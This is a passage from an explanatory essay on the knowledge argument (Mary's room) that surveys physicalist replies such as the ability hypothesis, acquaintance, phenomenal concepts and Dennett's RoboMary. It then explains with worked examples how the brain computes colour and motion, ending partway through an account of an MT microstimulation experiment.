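Lewis described a machine with two parts. One is a data bank that stores information, reasons with it and answers questions. The other recognises patterns by making a template of each pattern it meets and comparing later patterns with these templates. If the machine cannot make templates from descriptions, it could have a full description of a pattern it had never met and still be unable to recognise it. Meeting the pattern would give it a template, and so the ability to recognise the pattern, but no new information. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like that. The example shows that an entirely physical thing can have complete information and still lack an ability, but it does not show that an ability is all Mary lacks.

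Lewis had another argument for that in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), which grew out of a talk he gave in Melbourne in 1981. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, he thought the only alternative to the ability reply was that experience gives people a special kind of information, which rules out possibilities that all the physical information leaves open. If there is such information, physicalism is false. The ability reply explains just as much and is compatible with physicalism, so we should prefer it. This will not persuade anyone who already doubts physicalism, but Jackson was trying to refute physicalism, so Lewis needed only a believable account of what Mary gains that does not include a new fact.

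Janet Levin objected to the ability reply in 1986, arguing that someone who sees an unfamiliar colour also learns facts, such as how similar it is to other colours and how it affects other mental states. Michael Tye answered that the ability reply allows for this, as long as people could learn those facts in some other way. Mary could read in her room that orange lies between red and yellow, and Jackson granted that lectures could teach her such comparisons. The facts Levin describes therefore do not seem to be the ones Mary was missing.

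Precise shades cause further problems, because people can tell apart many more shades than they can remember. Someone looking at a particular red on a paint chart knows what it is like, but a minute later may be unable to imagine it exactly or pick it out from its neighbours. Conee and Torin Alter used a more extreme case, a person who cannot imagine colours at all but still knows what green is like while looking at something green. If they are right, someone can know what a colour is like without being able to imagine it. Conee also argued that someone can be able to imagine a colour without knowing what it is like. His example is Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she learns that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she knows. Conee said that she can now imagine cherry red but does not know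 what it is like until she does so.

Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, extended the objection to the other abilities. A person who sees red for the first time can know what it is like before having any memory of it, so the ability to remember is not necessary. The ability to recognise is not sufficient, because there is evidence that people can recognise some types of visual experience the first time they have them, without working anything out. Knowing what red is like cannot require all three abilities together either, because each of them would then be necessary, and memory is not.

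Tye conceded that none of Lewis's abilities is necessary for knowing what an experience is like. As a compromise, he proposed that a person knows this either by having those abilities or by having the experience now, attending to it, and thinking of it as "this". But someone who thinks "this is an experience of red" knows that something is the case, so Tye had to add that a physical fact makes the thought true. Jackson's argument is about what Mary learns when she first looks at the tomato. On Tye's account, abilities don't explain that, though they do explain how she knows what red is like the next day with her eyes shut.

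Loar pointed to another sign that Mary gains knowledge of facts. She can now reason that if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that. The clause after "if" must be true or false, and an ability is neither. Brie Gertler objected to Lewis that people can recognise an experience of red by its look because they know what seeing red is like, so that knowledge cannot consist in the ability.

There is also a dispute about whether knowing how is different from knowing that in the first place. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is not, and some philosophers have concluded that the ability reply must fail. Stoljar suggests in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) that Lewis has the resources to answer. One possible answer starts from a point made by Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, that Lewis used the word "information" in a special sense. For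 Lewis, to gain information was to rule out possibilities. Even if Mary's new know-how were knowledge of some fact, his defence of physicalism would survive as long as that fact ruled out nothing that her physics had left open. This is a reasonable way to save the defence, but it gives up the claim that made the ability reply distinctive, since Mary may then learn that something is the case after all. (Jackson himself accepted the ability reply in 2003, as part of a wider change of mind about experience.)

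### Acquaintance

In 1994 Conee proposed that Mary is like a person who visits a city for the first time after years of studying maps, photographs and histories of it. He argued that she gains acquaintance, a third kind of knowledge distinct from knowledge of facts and from abilities. Being acquainted with something means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality means experiencing it. Suppose that the look of red is a physical property of certain brain processes. In her room Mary can know everything about this property, including which experiences have it and when people have them. When she sees the tomato she becomes acquainted with the property but learns no new truth. Conee therefore rejects the same premise as Lewis, but the person who cannot imagine green is not a problem for his view, because that person is acquainted with green while looking at it. In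 2009 Tye also came to prefer this reply.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "acquaintance" is ambiguous. If it just means having the experience, the reply amounts to saying that Mary has a new experience when she leaves the room, which nobody denies. If it means a kind of knowledge, Conee has to explain why this knowledge includes no facts, since people who visit a city usually learn something about it.

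Gertler objected that the reply assumes that having an experience is the most direct way to know its quality, which is what a physicalist most needs to explain. She thought a dualist could explain this and a physicalist could not. People don't become acquainted with most physical properties of their brains, such as temperature and weight, just by having them. If the look of red is one more physical property, it is fair to ask what makes it different. One physicalist answer is that an experience, unlike a brain's weight, can become part of a thought about that experience. But this answer belongs to a theory of how people think about their experiences, and most philosophers who hold such a theory also accept that Mary learns something true.

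Yuri Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* discusses two plausible claims that are in tension. The first is that people know what an experience is like only if they have had it. The second is that this knowledge requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like?" Lewis and Conee explain why Mary needs the experience, but their accounts make it hard to see how she has learned an answer to that question. Loar and his allies try to accommodate both claims.

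### An old fact under a new concept

The most popular physicalist reply is that Mary does learn something when she sees the tomato, but the fact that makes her new belief true is a physical fact she had already learned from her lectures. Before seeing it, she lacked a phenomenal concept, a concept of an experience that one normally acquires by having the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this reply with the case of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and has also forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he discovers where he is, he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that he already knew the same fact in another way.

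Martine Nida-Rümelin, who defends the knowledge argument, used a variant of Mary's story to show that getting such a concept is only the first of two steps. Marianna also grows up without colour. She then moves to a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas, pictures of the sky or other things whose colour she could have known about beforehand. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and asks which of them looks the way a clear sky looks to most people. She has the concepts she needs to understand the question, but she may well guess red. She takes the second step when she goes outside and learns the answer. Mary takes both steps at once. Physicalists who use this reply agree that Marianna learns something when she sees the sky, but disagree with Nida-Rümelin about whether she learns a new fact.

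These physicalists need an account of phenomenal concepts that explains why Mary could not have one in her room. Loar compared them to the concept of a kind of cactus held by a walker who can recognise it as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist may have a different concept of the same kind, and neither of them could tell by reasoning alone that the two concepts refer to the same thing. But the walker picks out the cactus by how it looks, which is a further property. If Mary picks out a state of her brain by how it feels, the feel would seem to be a further property too, and perhaps not a physical one. Loar replied that the brain property triggers the phenomenal concept directly, with nothing in between.

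Like most physicalists who use this reply, Papineau holds that phenomenal concepts are special only as concepts and refer to nothing but material properties. In 2002 he compared them to quotation. A thought about an experience has the form "That state: …", and the experience itself fills the gap, as a word fills the space between quotation marks. He later gave up the comparison, but Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) defends a similar account. She argues that when people think about an experience they are having, the experience is part of the thought, and the thought refers to that kind of experience because it contains an example of it. A thought about water is different, because any neurons with the right connections to water can carry it. Her account would explain why Mary could not have the phenomenal concept of red in her room, where she had no experience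 of red to use. It also gives an answer to Gertler, because a thought that contains the experience it is about is as directly related to that experience as a thought could be.

Joseph Levine doubts that this is enough. He argues that the physical presence of a state in a thought does not explain how the state is present to the thinker's mind. The neurons that carry a thought contain potassium, for example, but having the thought does not make the thinker aware of that potassium.

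### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argued that no account of phenomenal concepts can do both things physicalists want. They want physics to explain why people have concepts with some special feature, such as Loar's directness, and they want that feature to explain people's epistemic situation with regard to consciousness, meaning which of their beliefs about it are true, justified and informative. His test is that one cannot coherently conceive of a complete explanation being true and the thing it explains being absent. Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts usually accept this test. They also accept that zombies, who are physically like us but have no experiences, are conceivable, though they think them impossible.

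Chalmers then asked whether we can conceive of zombies whose concepts lack the special feature. If we can, physics does not explain the feature, and physicalists have replaced one explanatory gap with another. If we cannot, zombies' concepts have the feature too. But he argued that zombies do not share our epistemic situation, so the feature does not explain that situation. Either way, the account fails to show how a purely physical being could be in our epistemic situation.

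The claim that zombies do not share our epistemic situation is the step that needs most defence. Chalmers imagined Zombie Mary, who leaves a black-and-white room just as Mary does. She can now sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so it is hard to see what she could learn that corresponds to Mary's discovery. He made the same point about Papineau's quotational account. If an engineer built a system that places one of its own internal states inside a thought, and then swapped that state for another with the same causes and effects, there would be no reason to expect the system to notice. If the embedded state were an experience from the start, the system could know what the experience is like, but an account that begins with experiences does not explain them physically.

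Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, answer that zombies do share our epistemic situation. They draw an analogy with Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar, who lives on a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ instead of H2O. When each says "Water is refreshing", both are right, though they are talking about different liquids. In the same way, a zombie who says "I am conscious" is talking about the states that do in zombies what experiences do in us, and is right to say it has them. Zombie Mary therefore learns as much as Mary does, but about different states. Chalmers had expected this answer and thought it changed the subject. He said that when people conceive of zombies, they conceive of beings with much poorer inner lives, not beings with something different but just as good. Carruthers and Veillet reply that zombies are still badly off, since their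 states do not feel like anything, but that this does not make their beliefs false.

Carruthers and Veillet also point out that a zombie twin of Chalmers would make every argument that Chalmers makes. It would find it conceivable that a physical duplicate of itself should lack "this", and it would conclude that physics leaves something out. The concept it expresses with "this" has no logical connection to its physical concepts, which explains why it reaches that conclusion even though it has no experiences. They argue that if concepts are enough to explain the zombie's reasoning, concepts should be enough to explain Chalmers's.

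This is a strong argument, and it relies on the same weakness as the objection that Jackson would have written his paper even if he had no qualia. But it mainly explains why people believe there is a gap between physics and experience. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation could exist, and says it would be more useful to someone like Dennett, who thinks the belief is mistaken. Loar and Balog agree with Chalmers that Mary gains knowledge, so they have to explain that knowledge as well as the belief.

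Balog thinks the dilemma adds no reason to reject her account beyond the arguments about Mary and zombies that the account was meant to answer. She also accepts that her side cannot force opponents to give up those arguments. She says reasoning alone favours neither position. In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) argues that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies could not be in our epistemic situation.

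Chalmers concedes that if a physicalist uses phenomenal concepts only to explain Mary's new knowledge, and deals with zombies in some other way, it is enough that Mary could learn inside her room how phenomenal concepts work. Loar's account seems to meet this condition, since a black-and-white lecture could explain what it is to recognise something directly. So the concept reply may well answer the knowledge argument even if it cannot explain why zombies seem conceivable.

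### RoboMary

Dennett thought that all these replies concede too much. In a 1991 passage that Johann (2010) reproduces on a blog, he complained that readers imagine a Mary who knows a lot, which is a poor guide to someone who knows everything physical. It is like imagining that a person is very rich to work out what would follow if that person owned everything. In Dennett's version, Mary's captors try to trick her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She is not fooled, because she knows how blue and yellow things affect the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she could use a brain scanner to check which of these effects the banana is having on her.

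Dennett's banana example does not prove much, because Mary identifies the colour only after she has seen it. A supporter of Jackson can agree that she would then say "so this is blue", and add that this is what she has just learned. For his reply to work, she must know what blue is like before she sees it. There is reason to doubt that she could, because people can learn physics whatever senses they have. A person whose visual system could not produce colour experiences might in principle know all the physics and still be unable to imagine blue. The psychologist Knut Nordby was a specialist in colour vision who was completely colour-blind, but he did not know everything physical, so his case does not settle the matter.

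In "What RoboMary Knows", Dennett described a robot to show how Mary might work out what seeing colour is like before she sees it. RoboMary is a standard Mark 19 robot whose hardware is ready for colour, except that her cameras are black and white. While she waits for colour cameras, she studies how other Mark 19s respond to coloured things and writes software that adds the right colours to the pictures from her own cameras. As a result, nothing surprises her when the colour cameras arrive.

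The obvious complaint is that this changes the case, because Jackson asked whether Mary could know what red is like from the physical facts alone, and RoboMary uses the facts to give herself the experience. A human Mary with the right electrodes could do that too, and nobody would say she had worked out what red is like without seeing it. Dennett therefore described another RoboMary, whose colour system is locked so that she cannot colour in her pictures. She builds a model of herself without the lock, calculates what state a ripe tomato would eventually put the model in, and adjusts her own state to match. Dennett insisted that this is the state an experience of red normally leads to, not the experience itself, so she then knows what seeing red is like without ever having seen it.

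This version avoids the charge that she secretly looks at red, but it does not fully avoid the complaint. The calculation gives RoboMary a complete description of the state before she adjusts anything. If the description were enough, she would not need to put herself into the state. A defender of Dennett could reply that people always change their brain states when they imagine something, and that it is unfair to call it cheating when a robot does the same thing more precisely. But then RoboMary can adjust herself in line with what she knows, and an ordinary Mary may not be able to. A Mary who could not would have all the information but lack an ability, which is Lewis's view and not Dennett's.

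Howard Robinson had objected that knowing what one would say and do on seeing red is different from knowing what it is like to see red. Dennett answered that nobody had yet explained the difference. Michael Beaton's *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) argues that Dennett's reasoning is flawed, but not because Dennett confuses two senses of "knows". Beaton thinks the dispute depends on whether Dennett is right to deny that subjective experience has any definite nature to be known. Readers who think it has one will probably feel that RoboMary leaves it out.

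### Physical facts that no lecture can teach

The remaining reply denies that Mary knew every physical fact before she left her room. In 1992, Owen Flanagan distinguished metaphysical physicalism, the usual claim about what exists, from linguistic physicalism, which adds that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. He thought that Mary's case might refute linguistic physicalism but not metaphysical physicalism. Perhaps the look of red is a physical property that a person can fully grasp only by seeing red. Alter argued in 1998 that Jackson needs, but never defended, the premise that people can learn all physical facts from descriptions.

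In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nida-Rümelin raises a difficulty for this reply: if a fact can be physical without being expressible in physical language, it is hard to understand what makes it physical. A dualist also believes that the look of red is a real property, that it depends on the brain and that science cannot fully describe it, so Flanagan has to say more than that the property is physical.

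Carl Hempel raised a problem with defining "physical" by reference to physics. Present-day physics is probably incomplete and partly wrong, so physicalists should not tie their view to it. But nobody knows what a finished physics would contain, so nobody can be sure that Mary could learn it in black and white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response. Future physics will presumably still be about structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how they change, and Mary could learn that from black-and-white lectures.

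On this definition, Mary's lectures could still leave something out. Physics describes what an electron does, but an electron may also have an intrinsic nature that its behaviour does not reveal. If the look of red depends on the intrinsic natures of things in the brain, Mary could know all of the structure and dynamics and still have something to learn. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. It is doubtful whether it is still physicalism, since it allows that consciousness, or something from which consciousness arises, may be as basic as mass or charge. Many of its supporters use the knowledge argument to argue for it. Alter, who once faulted the knowledge argument for a missing premise, is now one of them, and he defends the argument in *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023).

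## How the brain computes colour and motion, as found since the 1980s

Mary's lectures would have covered how the visual system gets from cone responses to the colour of a tomato. Researchers have learned much about this process, and a similar one for motion, since the 1980s. The brain has to calculate both colour and motion, although Galileo and Locke treated motion as physical and colour as dependent on the perceiver. No receptor in the eye responds to the colour of a surface as such, or to the direction in which a ball is rolling. Colour and motion are therefore processed features, meaning that a visual system calculates them from receptor signals and no single receptor signal carries them.

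### Differences between cones

A single cone's response cannot distinguish a change in brightness from a change in wavelength, so the visual system has to compare cones of different types. According to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, this comparison starts at the first connection in the retina, where horizontal cells control how receptors inhibit one another. The result is an opponent signal, which carries the difference between cone responses. In the earlier example with three lights, L minus M is −0.2 for one unit of green, 0.4 for yellow and 0.5 for red. Because L and M cones have similar sensitivities, their responses mostly rise and fall together, so encoding their sum and difference keeps the same information with less repetition.

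Opponent signals travel to the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. *Color responses of the human lateral geniculate nucleus* explains that in monkeys, the most numerous cells there carry the difference between L and M cone signals, while a smaller group compares signals from the short-wave cones with those from the other two types. Monkeys with lesions in the layers that contain the cells comparing L and M signals lose most of their sensitivity to colour.

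The colour a person sees when a single cone is stimulated can depend on the activity of the cones around it. *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones* describes an experiment in which researchers aimed tiny spots of light at individual M cones in people's eyes. The light had a wavelength of 543 nanometres, which does not stimulate the short-wave (S) cones. The same M cone could produce a sensation of green against a white background and of blue against a background that excited the surrounding S cones. M activity relative to L activity was about the same in both conditions, so it could not explain the difference.

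Textbooks often call the two opponent signals "red–green" and "blue–yellow". The names come from Ewald Hering, who proposed in the nineteenth century that red opposes green, blue opposes yellow and black opposes white. His pairs fit how people describe colours, since an orange can look both reddish and yellowish but nothing seems to look reddish and greenish at once. They fit the cells in the thalamus less well. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, describe the two directions there as reddish versus cyan and lavender versus lime.

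In 2023, Bevil Conway, Saima Malik-Moraleda and Edward Gibson argued that Hering's theory is wrong about both the appearance of colours and the brain. They think that the opponent cells in the retina are an efficient way to encode light, and that the familiar colour categories reflect what people use colour for. Hardly anyone doubts that opponent signals exist, but it is disputed whether they explain why colours look as they do. This affects the argument about qualia because philosophers such as C. L. Hardin, in a 1988 book, hoped that opponent cells would explain why purple looks like a mixture and one shade of green does not. If the cells' directions in colour space do not line up with pure red, green, blue and yellow, any such explanation has to come from later processing in the brain.

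### One surface under two lights

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lamp. In *Color constancy in real-world settings*, researchers lit participants' own objects with four strongly coloured lights. The cone responses to each object differed greatly between lights, and a patch cut out of a photograph of the scene would often get a different colour name. Yet objects in a full scene keep roughly the same apparent colour, which is called colour constancy. A small calculation shows how it could work.

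Suppose a surface reflects 0.6 of the light that L cones respond to and 0.3 of the light that M cones respond to. Under a neutral light, a white patch gives each cone type a signal of 1, and the surface's L signal minus its M signal is 0.30. Under a reddish light, the white patch gives an L signal of 1.5 and an M signal of 0.8, and the surface's difference rises to 0.66. Dividing each of the surface's signals by the white patch's signal for the same cone type restores the difference to 0.30.

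| | L | M | L − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, neutral light | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Surface, reddish light | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| White patch, reddish light | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Surface divided by white patch | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A surface that reflects 0.9 and 0.24 would produce the same cone responses under the neutral light as this one does under the reddish light. Its difference after division would be 0.66, compared with 0.30 for this one. So the cone responses from a surface are not enough to determine its apparent colour, and the visual system has to use the surroundings too. *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors* gives the example of a photograph in which a man's T-shirt looks yellow in the scene but green when cut out.

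Johannes von Kries suggested in the nineteenth century that each type of cone adjusts its own signal in this way, and the rule is a reasonable approximation for natural scenes. However, it needs a white reference, which the visual system has to estimate from the scene. The visual system might treat the brightest surface as white, which *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions* calls perhaps the simplest method, or it might assume that the scene averages to grey. Either assumption can be wrong. If the surface in the example were the brightest in view, the first method would divide its signals by themselves, giving 1 and 1, and the surface ought to look white.

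Division cannot always keep apparent colour constant, even with a perfect reference. Two surfaces can match under one lamp but not under another, like the yellow-reflecting surface and its match in the earlier example. Any rule that rescales the cone responses applies the same rescaling to both surfaces, so at least one must change its apparent colour when the lamp changes.

Human colour constancy also varies with the light. Pearce, Crichton and colleagues (2014), in *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised*, changed the lighting on real objects and tested whether people could tell. They reasoned that if people missed a change in the light, the surfaces must have looked the same. Constancy was best for bluish daylight, which is some evidence that the brain's calculation suits the lights people have usually lived under.

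### From V1 to V4

V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, contains cells that could do part of this calculation. *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception* divides V1's colour-responsive cells into single-opponent and double-opponent cells. Single-opponent cells take a difference between the signals of cone types and respond best to large areas of one colour. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* defines double-opponent cells as taking differences both between cone types and between neighbouring places. For example, a double-opponent cell might respond when L exceeds M in the centre of its patch of the visual field and M exceeds L around the centre. A reddish light over the whole scene raises L relative to M in both places, so its effects tend to cancel.

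Plain subtraction does not exactly cancel the effects of a change in light. In the example, L minus M under the reddish light is 0.66 for the surface and 0.70 for a white surround, which leaves −0.04, compared with 0.30 under the neutral light. Ratios work better. The ratio of L to M rises from 2 under the neutral light to 3.75 under the reddish one for the surface, and from 1 to 1.875 for white, so the surface's ratio is twice that of its surround under both lights. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so a double-opponent cell with roughly logarithmic inputs could respond identically under both lights.

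Nobody has shown that people achieve constancy in just this way. Estimates of how common double-opponent cells are depend on the definition. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* puts them at 5–10% of V1 cells, counting only cells that have circular patches and respond poorly to white light. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* cites 30%, counting cells that also respond well to edges in brightness. Most of the evidence comes from monkeys, and in May 2026 Nunez, Gordon and Shapley were still testing whether human V1 has the same two groups, single-opponent and double-opponent cells (*Chromatic Evoked Potentials produced by single-opponent and double-opponent cells in human V1*). *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* (2026) calls the neural mechanisms of constancy "poorly characterized".

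Signals pass from V1 through V2 and V3 to V4, an area on the underside of the brain towards the back. Some V4 cells in monkeys respond to the colour a patch appears to have, not to the wavelengths coming from it. Human brains have a similar region, though researchers disagree about its borders and call parts of it V4, V8 or VO1. Learning also affects activity in some of these areas. In *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, monkeys learned that certain shapes had certain colours and later saw the same shapes without colour. V2, V3 and V4 responded more to these than to equally familiar shapes with no learned colour, but V1 did not. Similarly, people may see a faint yellow tinge in a grey picture of a banana.

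### Reading colours from the cortex

If V4 represents colour as people see it, colours that look alike should produce similar activity there. Brouwer and Heeger tested this in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2009) by scanning five people while they looked at eight hues of equal lightness. The hues formed a circle, with roughly equal steps in appearance between neighbours. To keep their attention steady, participants watched for a particular sequence of black and white letters in the middle of the screen. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, and a program learned which pattern of activity went with which hue. Brouwer and Heeger then tested the program on scans it had not learned from.

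Using combined data from all five people, the program identified the hue from V1 activity 93% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Its accuracy was 73% for V4 and 32% for MT+, a region that responds to motion. For a single person's data, the average accuracy was only 56% in V1 and 33% in V4. The average level of activity in an area did not distinguish the hues, so the program must have relied on the pattern of activity within the area.

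Activity in V1 gave the most accurate predictions of which colour a person was viewing, but colours that look alike did not reliably produce similar patterns there. Brouwer and Heeger reduced the activity in each area to its two main directions of variation and plotted the hues on them. In V4 the hues formed something close to the colour circle, and in VO1 they did so with one exception. In V1, green, yellow and purple lay together on one side, with blue and the orange-reds on the other. When the researchers simulated an area containing only simple opponent signals, the hues were similarly out of order.

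They also left each hue out of a model's training in turn, then tested whether the model could identify it from brain activity that lay between the patterns for neighbouring hues. Accuracy fell from 81% to 45% in V1 but changed little in V4 and VO1. The brain seems to turn opponent signals into something closer to perceived colour somewhere between V1 and V4. However, the participants saw the hues under only one kind of lighting, so the experiment provides little evidence about colour constancy.

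Monkey studies support the change from V1 to V4, but not the finding that hues can be identified most accurately from V1. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports that direct imaging of the cortical surface identified eight hues better from V4 than from V1. Scanning people's brains from outside may favour V1 because of how its cells are grouped. If cells with different preferences are evenly mixed within each small block of tissue, the scanner detects no difference between hues, however well the cells distinguish them. Bohon and colleagues recorded from single cells in the monkey equivalent of the V4 region. The cells in its colour-sensitive patches best fitted a model in which each cell responds to a narrow range of hues, whereas the opponent signals of the thalamus are broad.

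The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) describes how Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels trained a program on some people's brain responses to colour and tested it on another person. They lined up the different brains by mapping how each responded to black-and-white patterns in different parts of the visual field. The program could then tell whether the new person was looking at red, green or yellow rings, though it had not been trained on any colour data from that person. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* adds that each colour has its own map in each brain area, and that these maps are consistent from person to person.

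This result makes it less likely that people's brains process red in wildly different ways. Anyone who thinks that similar brains have similar experiences can also conclude that red looks similar to different people. Locke, who thought that a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another, questioned that assumption. Bannert doesn't draw the further conclusion either. "We can't say that one person's red looks the same as another person's red," he said in Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way*. The study had 15 participants, all with normal colour vision, and used three colours at two levels of brightness. It also concerned large-scale differences in how strongly parts of the visual map respond to each colour, and these may not determine how a colour looks.

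### Detecting motion

A receptor can respond to light at one place and time, but motion involves at least two places and two times. In the 1950s, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt, who studied how beetles turn to follow moving patterns, proposed a circuit that combines them. Let A and B be the signals from two neighbouring receptors, and let d be a short delay:

output = A(t − d) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − d)

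Suppose each signal is 1 when light falls on the receptor and 0 when it does not. A spot crosses A and reaches B after the delay d. At that moment A's earlier signal is 1 and B's present signal is 1, so the first product is 1. The spot has now left A, and at the earlier time it had not reached B, so the second product is 0 and the output is 1 − 0 = +1. A spot going from B to A gives −1, and a steady light on both receptors gives 1 − 1 = 0.

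Two stationary lamps, one in front of each receptor, produce the same output, +1, if they flash in turn with the same delay. People also see movement when lights flash like this, and films depend on the same effect.

A single circuit of this kind gives no output for a spot that takes three times as long to cross, so a visual system needs many circuits with different delays. The output also depends on brightness as well as speed, and doubling the brightness of the spot quadruples it. In experiments on human perception published in 1931, J. F. Brown varied factors such as the viewer's distance, the size of the moving field and the brightness, and concluded that perceived speed does not follow directly from physical speed either.

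Local measurements also cannot determine the direction of motion on their own. Many V1 cells respond to motion in a particular direction, but each covers only a small part of the visual field. When a long straight edge crosses that part, the cell's response can depend only on the edge's speed at right angles to its length, because movement along its length changes nothing within that part. This is the aperture problem, and the solution is to combine measurements from edges with different orientations.

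Suppose a diamond with sides that slope at 45 degrees moves to the right at 10 degrees of visual angle per second. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) Through a small hole, one side seems to move up and to the right at about 7.1 degrees per second, and another seems to move down and to the right at the same speed. If x is the true horizontal speed and y is the true vertical speed, the first measurement requires x + y = 10, which many motions satisfy, for example 5 across and 5 up. The second requires x − y = 10. Only x = 10 and y = 0 satisfies both.

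The brain seems to do much of this combining in area MT, also known as V5, which receives signals from many V1 cells. In the 1970s, Semir Zeki found that most MT cells in monkeys respond best to motion in a particular direction. In the 1980s, Anthony Movshon and colleagues showed monkeys patterns made of two sets of moving stripes. V1 cells responded to the motion of each set, but some MT cells responded to the direction in which the whole pattern appears to move. MT is poorly suited to colour, since, as Liu (2005) notes, it receives only weak signals from the short-wave cones and each of its cells responds to a relatively large part of the visual field.

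### Motion without displacement, and displacement without motion

People can see motion without seeing anything change position, as the waterfall illusion shows. After someone has watched a waterfall for a minute or so, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards, yet they do not seem to get any higher. The usual explanation is that the brain compares the responses of cells that respond most to opposite directions of motion. Suppose that the upward and downward cells both respond at a level of 10 to a still scene, so that the difference is 0. If watching the water weakens the response of the downward cells to 6, the difference becomes 4 in favour of upward motion, and the still rocks seem to drift upwards.

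Colour has a similar aftereffect. After someone stares at a coloured patch, a white wall looks tinged with a roughly opposite colour. *Retinotopy and color sensitivity in human visual cortical area V8* found that displays that cause such afterimages activate the human colour area V8, as real colours do.

The opposite case is a patient known as L.M., whom Josef Zihl and colleagues first described in 1983. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) reviews her history. A blocked vein had damaged both sides of her brain towards the back. When Zihl met her, she was 43 and could no longer see things move. People and cars were "suddenly here and then there". Tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she could not tell when to stop. Crowded shops were almost impossible for her, and people's moving lips made it hard to listen to them. Her neurologist suspected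 the complaint might be partly psychological, because he had never heard of anything like it.

Tests confirmed what she described. In one, a spot moved at speeds from 2 to 20 degrees per second, and L.M. saw it move less often as the speed increased. In another, she had to judge when a target that had gone behind a mask would reach a marker. Her answers were very inaccurate above about 6 degrees per second, both in 1982 and in 1990. She had no motion aftereffects, and lights flashing in turn gave her an impression of movement only over short distances. But her colour vision and visual acuity were normal, and she could recognise objects and judge their distance. She eventually used her sense of distance to fill a cup, stopping when the tea was a centimetre below the rim. She could write a sample of text in 4 seconds with her eyes closed but needed 26 seconds with them open, because the sight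 of her moving hand interfered.

L.M. could therefore see a car in two places and know that it had moved, without seeing it move. A person can also see movement while knowing that the rocks have stayed still. These cases are good evidence that the brain treats motion as a separate feature, as the physiologist Sigmund Exner argued in 1881.

It is less certain that MT alone is responsible. *Area V5* points out that L.M.'s damage extended well beyond MT, and that she kept some ability to see and reach for slow-moving things. She could also recognise a person walking from a few moving lights on the joints. But monkeys without MT have similar difficulties, and *Akinetopsia as epileptic seizure* cites a study in which a magnetic pulse over MT briefly caused akinetopsia (motion blindness) in healthy people. Brain scans also suggest that MT is involved. When people looked at a display that they could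 see either as one moving light or as two blinking ones, a region including MT was active while they saw movement, though earlier areas responded equally in both cases.

There is also some evidence that people can still see motion after losing other kinds of vision. George Riddoch examined people with gunshot wounds to the back of the brain and found that nine out of ten could see movement in parts of the visual field where they could see neither shape nor colour. Zihl and Heywood are cautious about this finding because moving things may simply be easier to notice.

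### Losing colour

Damage to the underside of the cortex, around the human V4 region, can remove colour vision and leave much of the rest of vision intact. People with this condition, cerebral achromatopsia, typically describe the world as grey or washed out, though their cones still work. Doctors had described such patients since the nineteenth century, but many neurologists did not accept that the brain had a specialised region for colour. In 2005 the evidence was still weaker than for motion, and Liu described it as resting on fewer and more qualitative measurements. Damage from strokes and infections is not confined to single brain areas, so many patients who lose colour vision also have blind regions or trouble recognising faces.

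One patient, M.S., shows that a brain can use differences in wavelength without the person seeing colours. Charles Heywood, Alan Cowey and Freda Newcombe reported in 1991 that M.S. could not put coloured samples in order of hue, but could still detect the border between two colours of equal brightness. A likely explanation is that opponent cells early in the cortex still responded to the border, but M.S. had lost a later stage needed for seeing colours. A physicalist can take this as progress in locating what colour experience requires, though it does not explain why that stage should come with an experience.

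### Adding signals with an electrode

Lesions show what the brain needs for an ability, but a lost ability could be a side effect of damage elsewhere. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome instead added a signal to healthy monkey brains. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes how the monkeys watched a field of moving dots and looked towards one of two targets to indicate the overall direction, earning a drink if they were right. The task was difficult because only some of the dots moved together, while the rest jumped about at random. The researchers placed an electrode among MT cells that responded most to one direction, and on half the trials they passed a small current through it while the dots were on the screen.

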